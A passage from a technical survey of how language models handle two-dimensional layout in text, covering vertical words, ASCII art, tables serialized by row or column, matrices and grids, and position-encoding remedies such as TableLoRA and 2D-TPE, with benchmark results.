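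None of the models, including those fine-tuned on clean pages of vertical text, did well on 100 pages from Japanese public documents. Fine-tuning clearly helped Qwen, but not the other two models that Sasagawa and colleagues trained. The researchers suggest that those two could already follow the vertical order to some extent, and that real documents would make better training data.

English crosswords show a gap between directions too. In *CrossWordBench* (2025), models looked at images of completed puzzles and extracted the words. Pixtral-Large got 75% of the across words and 36% of the down words, and QVQ-72B got 72% and 14%.

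There seems to be no published test of vertical Japanese or Chinese supplied as text. A test in Chinese would show the effect of the layout with little added effect from splitting words, because Chinese characters carry much more meaning on their own than English letters do. When Zheng and colleagues split Chinese exam questions into single characters, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 77.8% to 74.2%.

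### ASCII art and acrostics

ASCII art is pictures made from keyboard characters, so recognising it as text also means relating characters on different lines. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 drawings by human artists and asked models to choose what each one showed from four options. The results include models from 2025. GPT-5 scored highest when the drawings were given as text, at 55.9%, and GPT-4o scored 43.4%. Guessing would score 25%, and people scored 98%. GPT-5 scored 87.8% when it received the same drawings as images.

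Models given the drawings as text did better on small ones. The researchers suggest that the distinguishing features of a small drawing often fit in a few consecutive characters, while those of a larger one are spread over many lines. This is consistent with models' difficulty reading vertical words, whose letters are on separate lines, though small drawings may also be easier to memorise from the web.

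As with vertical words, showing a model a method helped more than leaving it to reason. Qwen3-8B scored 28.3% normally and 27.2% with its reasoning mode on. Fine-tuning it on drawings with only the correct answers did not help either, but fine-tuning on analyses written by GPT-5 raised its score to 35.7%. The researchers doubt that the analyses gave the model a better sense of two-dimensional shape, and think it learned to recognise fragments and combine them.

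Scores on ASCII art depend heavily on the test. On *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 80% from text alone, nearly twice its score on ASCIIEval, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 62%. ASCIIEval drew its wrong options from the same group as the right one, such as other animals, and removed words from the drawings, which probably made it harder. ASCIIBench limited replies to 50 tokens, which left GPT-5-mini little room to reason. A single score from either test is therefore a poor measure of how well models recognize shapes in text.

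In an acrostic, the first letters of the lines spell a word down the page. Researchers have used acrostics to test models' writing. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), for example, includes an instruction to make the first letters of the sentences' last words spell a given word, which tests whether a model can plan its own text. There seems to be no published test of whether models notice an acrostic in text they read.

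Models can read some vertical relations well when the parts are whole words. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text grids containing up to eight named objects, with questions about where one object was relative to another. GPT-4.1 answered 90.1% of the questions correctly from the grid alone, compared with 85.8% from a description in sentences. Llama-3-70B also did slightly better with the grid, at 75.3% against 71.7%. The prompts included five worked examples that showed the kind of layout to expect, and the task did not require assembling words from letters.

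## Tables and grids: relations across rows and columns

A table stores part of its information in the positions of its entries. To find the price of a pear in a price list, a reader has to find the number in the "pear" row and the "price" column. When a model receives the list row by row, entries in the same row are next to each other, but entries in the same column are separated by other entries.

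### Distance in a flattened grid

If each row of a grid has $C$ cells, and every cell and line break is one token, the cell below a given cell is $C+1$ tokens later, while its right-hand neighbour is only 1 token later. The cell $k$ rows down is $k(C+1)$ tokens later, so in a table with 10 columns and 50 rows of data, the last entry in a column is 550 tokens after its header.

Writing the table column by column swaps the two directions. With $R$ rows, the cell below is 1 token later and the right-hand neighbour is $R+1$ tokens later. Putting a comma or a vertical bar between cells doesn't remove the imbalance. In row-by-row text with $C$ columns, the horizontal distance becomes 2 and the vertical distance $2C$.

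As with the nine-word grid, an attention head that looks back a fixed distance can follow a column only if the cells are equally long. Suppose "pomegranate" takes three tokens and every other cell takes one:

```
fig 40 3
pomegranate 7 12
pear 25 2
```

The distance from each cell to the one below it is then:

| | Fruit | Stock | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row to second row | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second row to third row | 6 | 4 | 4 |

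Without the long word, all six distances would be 4. In general, if the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ has $\ell_{r,c}$ tokens, the distance from its start to the start of the cell below is

$$d_{r,c}=\sum_{k=c}^{C}\ell_{r,k}+1+\sum_{k=1}^{c-1}\ell_{r+1,k}$$

The first sum covers the cell itself and the rest of its row, the 1 is the line break, and the second sum covers the cells that come first in the next row. A long name in any of these cells changes the distance.

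A model could also find a column by counting. The third entry after a line break belongs to the third header, however many tokens the entries have. Counting to three is easy, but counting to the 40th entry in a row is not. (Some models built for tables avoid the problem by giving each token a row number and a column number.)

### Row by row or column by column

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested how the shape of a table and the order of its text work together. They generated tables of random values, each with 256 cells, and wrote every table in two ways. With the fruit table, the two formats would look roughly like this:

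```
Row by row                     Column by column

columns: fruit stock price     fruit: fig pomegranate pear
fig 40 3                       stock: 40 7 25
pomegranate 7 12               price: 3 12 2
pear 25 2
```

Each question gave a value from one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, such as the price in the row where the fruit is "pear". The models had to reply with the value alone, so they could not reason in writing.

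The tables came in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns, with 300 tables of each shape. The researchers tested three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. This table shows how far column-by-column text was ahead of row-by-row text, in percentage points:

| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
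| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-by-row text worked much better for tall tables, and column-by-column text worked much better for wide ones. Width alone therefore doesn't make a table hard. Even with the better format, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered only about 49% of questions correctly on the tallest tables and 42% on the widest.

The amount of counting could explain the reversal. When a table with 4 rows and 64 columns is written row by row, the model has to find that the requested header is, say, the 40th and then find the 40th entry in the row. If the same table is written column by column, the model only has to find that the known value is third in its column and take the third value from the requested column. In a table with 64 rows and 4 columns, the column-by-column text requires the long count.

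The wrong answers fit this account. Ma and colleagues traced each one back to the cell it came from:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Right row | Right column | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows × 64 columns, row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows × 4 columns, column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

Picking a cell at random would get the shorter dimension right 25% of the time and the longer one 1.6%. The model usually found the right record but returned the wrong field when the text ran row by row, and found the right field but returned it for the wrong record when the text ran column by column. Ma and colleagues call this pattern relational locality. Each format keeps the parts of one relation together, so the model must recover the other by matching positions.

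The column-by-column format also put each header next to its values, and accuracy depended heavily on this. On a separate set of tables in 16 shapes, average accuracy was 36.4% for column-by-column text with headers next to their values, 34.0% for row-by-row text, and 6.0% for column-by-column text with all the headers listed at the top. With the headers at the top, the model has to count twice, once to find the right column and once to find the right entry in it.

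The study includes no format that puts each value's header beside it, as in JSON, a common data format that can repeat the column names in every row. Such a format might have helped with both tall and wide tables. The researchers ran a test with labeled cells, but discarded it after finding that the labels repeated the known value beside every cell, which gave away the row.

Counting is probably not the whole explanation, because grouping also mattered in a task that needs no counting. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B lists of labelled numbers and asked which number occurred under both of two labels. They kept the same records and changed only their order:

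```
grouped       red=3 red=8 red=5 blue=3 blue=9 blue=1
interleaved   red=5 blue=3 red=8 blue=1 red=3 blue=9
```

The real lists had four labels. With 8 numbers per label, accuracy was 36% when the records were grouped and 24% when they were fully interleaved. With 16 per label, it was 33% and 11%. Every number had its label attached in both versions, so the improvement came from keeping related records together.

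All of these results come from small models and random data, and Ma and colleagues say they have not identified a mechanism. Real tables should be easier, because a model can often recognise a column by its contents. For example, a date is unlikely to belong in a price column. It would be useful to repeat the test with models that can reason before answering, since a model that writes out the row with its headers no longer has to count silently.

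### Matrices and boards as text and as images

Lo and colleagues compared text with images on three tasks: transposing a matrix, computing one step of Conway's Game of Life, and LU decomposition. In the Game of Life, each cell of a board lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. LU decomposition means writing a matrix as the product of two others, one with zeros above the diagonal and one with zeros below it.

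The text model was GLM-4-9B. The image model, Glyph, connects GLM to an image encoder and received a picture of the matrix or board in its normal layout. The researchers trained both models on each task. The board tasks also used all-or-nothing scoring, while an LU answer counted as correct if its two factors multiplied back to the original matrix.

| Task | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Transpose, 12×12 | 92.7% | above 90% |
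| Transpose, 20×20 | 0.8% | 90.8% |
| Game of Life, 4×4 | 86.5% | above 99.7% |
| Game of Life, 8×8 | 46.6% | above 99.7% |
| LU, trained and tested on 3×3 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| LU, trained on 3×3, tested on 4×4 | 15.3% | 88.4% |

The drops on the first two tasks look similar but probably have different causes. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, accuracy per entry fell from 99.95% on 12×12 matrices to 98.8% on 20×20 ones, so the error rate rose more than twentyfold. On the same assumption, accuracy per cell in the Game of Life fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so most of the drop on that task comes from having to get 64 cells right instead of 16.

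Token distances may explain part of this difference. Every cell in the Game of Life is a 0 or a 1, so the number of tokens between a cell and the one directly below it is the same across the board. The matrices mix entries like 9 and −946, which can take different numbers of tokens, so the same distance can vary within a matrix. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, only transposing requires the model to write the entries in a new order.

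In the text condition, errors in the transposed matrices clustered towards the lower right. The model writes the entries there last, so some errors may come from the model losing its place while writing rather than misreading the input.

Both models had difficulty generalising to matrices larger than those in their training data. When Lo and colleagues trained on a mixture of 12×12, 14×14 and 16×16 matrices, the text model scored 57.4% on 16×16 matrices and 4.1% on 18×18. The image model scored 95.4% on 16×16 matrices but also lost accuracy on larger ones.

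After training on a mixture of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices, the text model scored below 1% on LU decomposition at every size, while the image model scored between 69.2% and 98.8%. This striking gap is less informative than it looks, because the text model had scored 99.8% on 3×3 matrices when trained on those alone, which suggests that the mixed-size training run itself went wrong. The task used reinforcement learning, which can fail to get started if a model rarely produces a correct answer.

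Images could help for reasons unrelated to layout, so the researchers also drew the row-by-row text, including its brackets and commas, as an image. This version did worst at every size they tested. The normal layout drawn as an image did best, and ordinary text was in between, so turning text into an image does not help by itself. However, the row-by-row text wrapped at the edge of the image, which could put unrelated entries underneath each other. This misleading alignment may have done harm beyond the loss of the correct alignment.

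The result also held in a smaller comparison with two Qwen models of 3 billion parameters. The text model transposed 97.3% of 4×4 matrices, 34.0% of 6×6 matrices and no 8×8 matrices, while the image model got at least 97.6% right at each size. The text model was a base model and the image model was instruction-tuned, so this pair is not well matched. GLM could transpose 12×12 matrices from text with the same serialization that Qwen failed on at 8×8.

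Lo and colleagues acknowledge that their text and image models differ in tokenization, prior training and the image encoder as well as layout. They present the study as a comparison of two practical ways to supply a grid and do not claim to have isolated the effect of layout.

### Puzzles with vertical shapes

Tests in 2023 had already shown a difference between rows and columns. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

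Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 the grids as text, with one number or colour word per cell. They chose 50 puzzles because a simple search program could solve them, and GPT-4 solved 13. To find out why it failed on the others, they made pairs of puzzles that differed only by a quarter turn. In the text, a horizontal bar becomes a run of neighbouring tokens, while a vertical bar becomes one token on each of several lines.

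They also tried replacing the grid with a list of its objects, which a separate program produced. The table shows how many of the 50 puzzles GPT-4 solved.

| Puzzle type | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4 solved 46 of the horizontal "fill" puzzles, so it could work out the rule. It solved only 1 of the same puzzles turned sideways, which shows that it could not apply the rule, or could not recognise the shapes, when the shapes were spread over several lines. With object lists, the gap almost disappeared.

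Besides restoring the shapes, the lists may have shown GPT-4 which features mattered, because the program grouped each puzzle's cells into objects in the way that had worked best for its own solution. GPT-4 solved 81 of the 400 ARC training puzzles without object lists and only 97 with them, so orientation and grouping were far from its only problems. It also struggled with some puzzles that fit on a single line, solving 33 of 50 when the rule was to move a block by one cell but 12 of 50 when the rule was to move it by three.

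Showing the puzzles as images did not help in an early, informal test. Xu and colleagues uploaded all 50 to the version of ChatGPT that had just gained vision, and it solved 2.

These scores come from a 2023 model and do not measure how well later models solve ARC puzzles. They are now mainly useful as a clean comparison between two orientations of the same puzzle.

### Shuffling the rows and columns of real tables

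Reordering a table's rows or columns usually doesn't change the right answer, but it can when a question asks about a position, such as the first row. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Power of Order* that order affected the answers to 3% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. They removed those questions before testing. They also tested on TAT-QA, which uses financial reports, and FeTaQA. The tables had about 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns on average.

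Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one. The table shows the average scores for two commercial models.

| Order of the table | GPT-4o, WikiTableQuestions | GPT-4o, TAT-QA | Gemini 2.5, WikiTableQuestions | Gemini 2.5, TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rows reversed | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Columns reversed | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
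| Both shuffled at random | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Worst of 20 shuffles | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On FeTaQA, a random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score only from 0.94 to 0.90, so the damage depends heavily on the questions.

The last row of the table may overstate the effect of layout, because it uses the worst answer from 20 shuffles for each question. A model that answered wrongly at random 5% of the time, regardless of layout, would make at least one mistake in 20 tries on 64% of the questions. Sending the model the original table 20 times would show how much of the drop is due to layout.

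Reversing the columns did more harm than reversing the rows in all these comparisons. *FREB-TQA* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that systems for answering questions about tables were more vulnerable to shuffled columns than to shuffled rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because, in row-by-row text, reordering the rows moves each row as a block, while reordering the columns changes the sequence of tokens inside every row. Row order still matters to some extent, and *FREB-TQA* found that accuracy depended strongly on the position of the row containing the answer.

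For open models, Dong and colleagues searched for the most damaging order. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible orders, too many to try, so they let each position in the table hold a weighted blend of several rows or columns. Blends can change gradually, so the researchers could use gradients to adjust the weights to make the correct answer less likely. An extra term in the calculation pushed each blend towards a single row or column, and at the end they took the nearest real order. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on WikiTableQuestions from 0.46 to 0.22, while one random shuffle lowered it to 0.31.

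Dong and colleagues looked inside this model for one question, about which sports competition had the highest average attendance. In the damaging order, the cell with the right competition received less than a quarter as much attention from the answer's tokens as it did in the original order. More attention went from the start of one row to the end of the previous row, where the adjacent cells are unrelated. They conclude that the new order led the model to the wrong evidence. But the reply they print gives the highest attendance as 62, which looks like a garbled version of the correct figure, 62,202. The model seems to have found roughly the right number and then failed to name the competition, so this example is weak support for their explanation.

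Shuffling a table's columns does not always lower accuracy. Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, asked GPT-3 basic questions such as which row contains a given value. Shuffling the columns made no significant difference in any of the four formats they report. Shuffling the rows lowered accuracy on this question from 82.9% to 38.3% when the table was written as Python code, but only from 78.9% to 72.3% in JSON. The JSON version put each row's number beside the row's contents, which may be why accuracy fell so little, while the Python version listed each column separately. As in the tests by Ma and colleagues, placing a label next to what it labels seems to help.

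*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 28,136 questions on 25 table tasks that professionals face, such as cleaning data and writing spreadsheet formulas. Recent models were less sensitive than earlier ones to whether a table was in Markdown, JSON or another format, but shuffling rows or columns could still lower their performance. Long tables also remained difficult, particularly when a task required reasoning down a column. The best model, GPT-5, scored 69.6% overall.

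The most recent test suggests that average accuracy can hide much of the models' sensitivity to rearrangement. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. Four were decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In one task, the models classified a single row, for example by predicting from four numbers about a blood donor whether that person would donate again.

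Reordering the columns, along with their names and descriptions, changed 15% to 23% of these classifications. Changing the format changed 12% to 21%. Repeating the same request changed only 2% to 9% of the open models' classifications, so random variation cannot explain most of these changes. Yet the overall score moved by less than a point for some models and by at most 7 points for others. The decisions that changed were mostly borderline, and the models got such decisions right about as often as wrong.

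Zhang and colleagues found that about a third or more of every model's classifications changed under at least one rewrite of the table. GPT-6 Luna had the highest share, at 42.8%, but its answers also varied when the request stayed the same. Such changes may largely cancel out when a company estimates how many customers will leave, but they matter much more to a person whose loan application depends on the order of the columns.

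The models were more stable when they had to decide whether a table supported a claim. Changing the table's format or order altered 4% to 12% of the open language models' verdicts. This is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Dong and colleagues found for GPT-4o on small tables. Rearrangement may affect yes-or-no verdicts less than answers the model has to write out, or newer models may have improved. Testing the same models on both kinds of question would show which explanation is right.

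### Turning a table on its side

Transposing a labelled table keeps every fact but moves the headers from the top to the side. In *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions. In one condition the model reasoned in writing, and in the other it wrote Python code to query the table.

| Table | Written reasoning | Python code |
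|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Rows shuffled | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| Transposed | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| Rows shuffled, then transposed | 37.5% | 9.0% |

Some of the loss from shuffling may come from the few questions whose answers depend on row order, which Liu and colleagues did not remove. The two changes together caused a loss of 22 points, more than the sum of their separate losses (about 16).

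Code failed on transposed tables because the model kept writing commands for an ordinary table. To count how often an athlete came first, for instance, it wrote code that selected the column named "Position", but after the transposition "Position" was the name of a row. A model that reads the table as text can still connect "Position" with the values beside it, but code has to match the table's exact structure.

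Like GPT-4 with vertical words, GPT-3.5 could interpret an unusual table layout once the prompt drew attention to it. When Liu and colleagues asked whether a table needed transposing, the model correctly identified only 32.5% of the transposed tables. But when they also showed it the first row and first column and asked which contained the headings, it was right for 94.8% of the same tables. It was much worse at transposing the tables itself, and got only about half of them right.

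Singha and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-3. When they transposed a JSON table and asked which column contained a given value, accuracy fell from 65% to zero. The model often replied with the old column names, which were now row names. But its accuracy at finding the value at a given row and column rose from 71.4% to 92.3%.

The format also affected how well GPT-3 could transpose a table when asked to. It scored 100% with JSON, 99% with comma-separated values and 34% with Markdown, on a measure that gives credit for each correct cell. Singha and colleagues think JSON helps because it repeats the headers in every row, so the model can transpose the table one line at a time without going back to the top.

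Orientation also matters for search systems, which have to find the right table before a model can read it. These systems turn each table into a vector and compare it with a vector for the question. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found that all three standard methods it tested got substantially worse when the tables were transposed. A method that makes a separate vector for each row also lost accuracy. A row in an ordinary table usually holds several facts about one person or product, but after transposition it holds one kind of fact about all of them, which is a poor match for a question about just one.

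Training explains part of this. In *FREB-TQA*, further training on transposed tables improved the models that received it, but they still performed much worse than GPT-3.5.

### Composing pictures in code

Models can handle two-dimensional space much better when positions appear in the text as numbers. The instruction "draw a red circle centred at row 12, column 12" gives the location, so a model does not have to work it out by counting tokens.

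*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) separates two skills that earlier drawing tests had mixed together. In its benchmark, AM-Bench, models write short programs that draw pictures on a 24-by-24 grid, using commands for shapes such as rectangles, circles and lines. In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape. In the layout task, the prompt names only a subject, and the model has to decide where everything goes.

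The eight models tested were all open, had 8 to 34 billion parameters, and were trained only on text and code. The translation score was the overlap between the drawn shapes and the intended ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 1 for every model, and the averages ranged from 0.93 to almost 1. The models differed widely on the layout task, where two vision models rated the pictures from 0 to 5. The stricter one gave GLM-4 32B an average of 3.57 and CodeLlama 34B an average of 1.75. Since all eight models could place shapes from a full description, the gap must come mainly from deciding on an arrangement.

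The ratings are noisy for single pictures, but both judges ranked the eight models in the same order. The judges agreed with people on 77% to 82% of pairs of pictures, counting only pairs where two human raters agreed with each other and the judge had a preference.

The average rating also rose by 0.37 when the models wrote SVG, a common format for web graphics, instead of the benchmark's own commands. Nedungadi and colleagues redrew the SVG pictures at the same low resolution, so sharper images don't explain the increase. They suspect that models have seen a lot of SVG in training and may partly be reproducing familiar drawings. A layout score therefore reflects the format as well as the model's spatial ability. *PixelBench* (2026) summarizes earlier work on drawing through code as showing that models have usable knowledge of geometry but do worse when a task requires precision.

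Nedungadi and colleagues tested whether models plan a picture before they start to draw. They trained a simple predictor to read the future layout from a model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt. For all eight models, it did better than a predictor that used only the words of the prompt. For two models, they also separated what the model drew into the part it shared with other models and the part specific to it, and the vectors predicted only the shared part. Before drawing, the models seem to represent where a house on a hill would normally go, but not the particular version they are about to produce.

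The researchers then interrupted GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B partway through a drawing. They kept each model's first shape and added its second, either in the original place or somewhere the model would not otherwise have drawn. When the second shape was in its original place, GLM-4 drew more shapes in 43.8% of cases and Gemma in 2.5%. When the shape was moved, the figures rose to 84.6% and 41.2%. A smaller move had a smaller effect.

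They conclude that the models keep track of the picture so far and build it step by step, without following a fixed plan. The claim that the models track the picture is well supported, because only the coordinates in the text had changed. It is more doubtful that they have no plan. The researchers had proposed that a model with a plan would treat a misplaced shape as an error to correct, and the models could have been correcting the error when they drew more shapes after the move. Checking whether they redrew the missing shape in its original place would help distinguish the two explanations.

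## Ways to make models less sensitive to layout

The models in AM-Bench could place shapes accurately when the prompt gave them coordinates. Many remedies for layout problems similarly supply position information that the flattened text leaves implicit. The simplest remedies change only the prompt.

### Changing the prompt

Tests on tall and wide tables showed that accuracy depends on which cells are next to each other in the text, so keeping related cells together should help. But which cells are related depends on the question, so no single order suits every question about the same table. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *2D-TPE*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on several table tasks, once with row-by-row text and once with column-by-column text. Row-by-row text was better on HiTab, which asks questions about tables with layered headers (66.3% against 60.5%). Column-by-column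 text was slightly better for deciding what type of data a column holds.

Another option is to label every cell. *Orthogonal Hierarchical Decomposition for Structure-Aware Table Understanding with Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites a table so that each value appears with its full chain of row and column headers. This matters most when headers repeat. *TableLoRA* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a table of low-income rates, in which each age group has its own row called "not a visible minority". When asked about Canadian-born women aged 15 to 24, a fine-tuned Llama model gave a figure for children under 15.

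Labels make the input longer. Adding a row header and a column header to each cell roughly triples the length if every cell and header is one token.

The labels also need to help the model answer the question. When He and colleagues wrote each cell's row and column numbers into the text, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's accuracy on HiTab fell from 43.0% to 31.1%. A question about women aged 15 to 24 does not mention row 9, so the numbers add length without matching anything in the question. The study did not test labelling cells with their headers.

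### Restoring the usual order first

A model can also put rearranged text back in order before answering. Doing this in written reasoning helped with moderately scrambled words but not with badly scrambled ones. *Table-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to identify the relevant region of a table as they reason, which requires less copying than rewriting the whole table.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce two-symbol strings of length 128 to about 4,000, and to turn lists of 200 to 500 numbers into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones was often well below 50%.

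As with the transposed matrices, a copy counts as wrong if it contains a single mistake. If errors were independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per symbol would copy only 37% of 1,000-symbol strings correctly. The researchers also deliberately chose repetitive strings, so most tables should be easier to copy.

Repetitive text is harder for models to copy because they seem to copy partly by matching context, as induction heads do. Suppose a model is copying "a b a b a c" and has written "a b a". The last two symbols, "b a", appear twice in the original, followed once by "b" and once by "c". A model that matches only those two symbols cannot tell which comes next. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repeats were intact. A table with long runs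 of zeros could cause similar errors.

A program that reads a table from a file avoids copying errors, because a command to sort or transpose the table moves every entry exactly. The errors can return if the model has to type the table into the program. The code also has to match the table's layout. GPT-3.5 wrote code for an ordinary table even when the table was transposed, so its program should have checked the headers first.

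Using code with tables is well established. Li and colleagues describe earlier systems in which models write Python or SQL (a database query language), and some that alternate between reasoning and running code. But nobody seems to have published a test of code tools on deliberately rearranged tables in 2025 or 2026. The old result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about current models, which write much better code.

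### Row and column numbers inside the model

Row and column numbers can be more useful inside the model than in the prompt. He and colleagues added them to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small extra matrices. Their version, TableLoRA, computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx+B_{\mathrm{tab}}\big(E_{\mathrm{row}}(r)+E_{\mathrm{col}}(c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector as it enters part of a layer, $h$ is the result, and $W_0$ holds the original weights. $A$ and $B$ are the small matrices of ordinary LoRA. In the last term, which is new, $E_{\mathrm{row}}(r)$ and $E_{\mathrm{col}}(c)$ are short learned vectors for the token's row and column numbers, and $B_{\mathrm{tab}}$ expands their sum to full size.

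All cells in a column have the same $E_{\mathrm{col}}(c)$, however many tokens separate them. In the fruit table, the three tokens of "pomegranate" all get the number of the first column, so the word's length doesn't affect the column numbers of the cells after it. TableLoRA also adds special tokens that mark the start of the table, each row and each cell.

| Method, with Llama 2 | Accuracy on HiTab |
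|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.0% |
| LoRA with about twice as many trained parameters | 43.1% |
| Row and column numbers added only to the input vectors | 39.0% |
| TableLoRA without the special token encoder | 47.2% |
| Full TableLoRA | 48.9% |

TableLoRA trains 0.130% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.062% for ordinary LoRA. The extra parameters alone do not explain the gain, as the second row of the table shows. Repeating the position information in every layer seems to matter, since adding it only at the input lowered accuracy.

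The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. On the same test, TableLoRA raised Llama 3's score from 57.1% to 58.6%, while fine-tuning all the model's parameters gave 61.6%. TableLoRA is most useful when full fine-tuning is impractical.

Row and column numbers don't show which headers belong together. *DeepTable* (2026) gives the example of two columns called "2015" under different main headers. It averages learned vectors for all the headers on the path to a cell and adds the result to the row and column information, so cells under the two "2015" headers get different vectors.

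### Two-dimensional rotary encodings

Rotary embedding can also use two position numbers. The usual method divides the pairs of components in each query and key into two groups, and rotates one group by row number and the other by column number. With the same symbols as in the ordinary rotary formula, but with $p$ numbering the pairs, the score is

$$s=\sum_{p\in\text{row group}}a_pb_p\cos(\varphi_p+\Delta_{\text{row}}\,\theta_p)+\sum_{p\in\text{column group}}a_pb_p\cos(\varphi_p+\Delta_{\text{col}}\,\theta_p)$$

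where $\Delta_{\text{row}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{col}}$ are the numbers of rows and columns between the two tokens. A head can then attend to "one row up, same column" directly.

Wen and colleagues applied this to plain text. A token's row number is the number of line breaks before it, and its column number is the number of tokens since the last line break. If a string and its copy are on separate lines, each copied symbol is a fixed number of columns from its original, however long the string is. When tokens are numbered in a single sequence, the distance grows with the string's length. The researchers prove that no one-layer transformer whose positional encoding depends only on that sequential distance can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet.

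They trained models from scratch with both encodings and then fine-tuned them on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. This table shows how often the largest models, with 1.4 billion parameters, copied new strings exactly. These new strings had a more complicated repeating structure than the fine-tuning strings.

| Test length | Ordinary rotary | Two-dimensional rotary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.6% | 100% |
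| 2,000 | 8.7% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.6% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 87.3% |

The new encoding did little harm to performance on other tasks. The average score on common-sense tests was 46.8% with it and 45.9% without it, though the smallest model's score fell by a point. Both models had the same training in copying, so that training does not explain the advantage. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with ordinary rotary embedding, still made errors after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

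The method relies on line breaks, so on text with few of them it works almost the same as ordinary rotary embedding. A second version, which learns its own coordinates, still copied long strings when an asterisk replaced the line break.

Tables pose another problem because the column number counts tokens instead of cells. Counting from 0, the price "3" in the first row of the fruit table has column number 2, but the price "12" in the next row has column number 4 because "pomegranate" takes three tokens. The encoding should suit a word written down the left edge of a page, where every letter has column number 0. But these experiments tested copying, so we don't yet know whether it helps with vertical words or tables.

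2D-TPE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, handles long cells better. Each token gets one position number from reading the table row by row and another from reading it column by column. Every attention head calculates its output in both orders and mixes the results:

$$o=w_{\text{row}}\,o_{\text{row}}+w_{\text{col}}\,o_{\text{col}}$$

A small network chooses the weights $w_{\text{row}}$ and $w_{\text{col}}$ separately for each token and head. Training pushes the network to clearly favour one order, because blending the two lowered accuracy. In column order, "3" and "12" are neighbours, apart from any separators, no matter how long the fruit's name is. The causal mask also follows the chosen order, so a cell can attend to some cells that come later in the original text.

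The researchers tested it on two artificial tasks. In one, the model lists all the starred cells in the same row or column as a given number. In the other, the model finds a value by following directions such as "five columns right and four rows down".

| Task and table size | Row by row | Column by column | 2D-TPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred cells, 10×10 | 90.5% | 86.5% | 99.7% |
| Starred cells, 20×20 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 89.8% |
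| Directions, 10×10 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| Directions, 20×20 | 18.8% | 15.7% | 54.7% |

The gains on real tables were much smaller. Accuracy on HiTab rose from 66.3% to 68.2%, and from 70.8% to 71.4% with Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that real columns are easy to recognise by their contents, so a model has less need for exact positions.

2D-TPE helped much more on wide tables, though. The researchers widened smaller HiTab tables from an average of about 8 columns to 36 by putting other tables on both sides. Accuracy then fell from 57.7% to 27.5% with row-by-row text, but only from 59.5% to 54.1% with 2D-TPE. The method added less than 2% to computation and memory, and made answers about 13% slower. The accuracy gain seems to justify these increases for wide tables, but hardly for small ones.

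*Enhancing Document Understanding with Group Position Embedding* applies a related idea to page layout. The method gives different groups of attention heads different position numbers, without changing the model's architecture.

### Models that ignore row order

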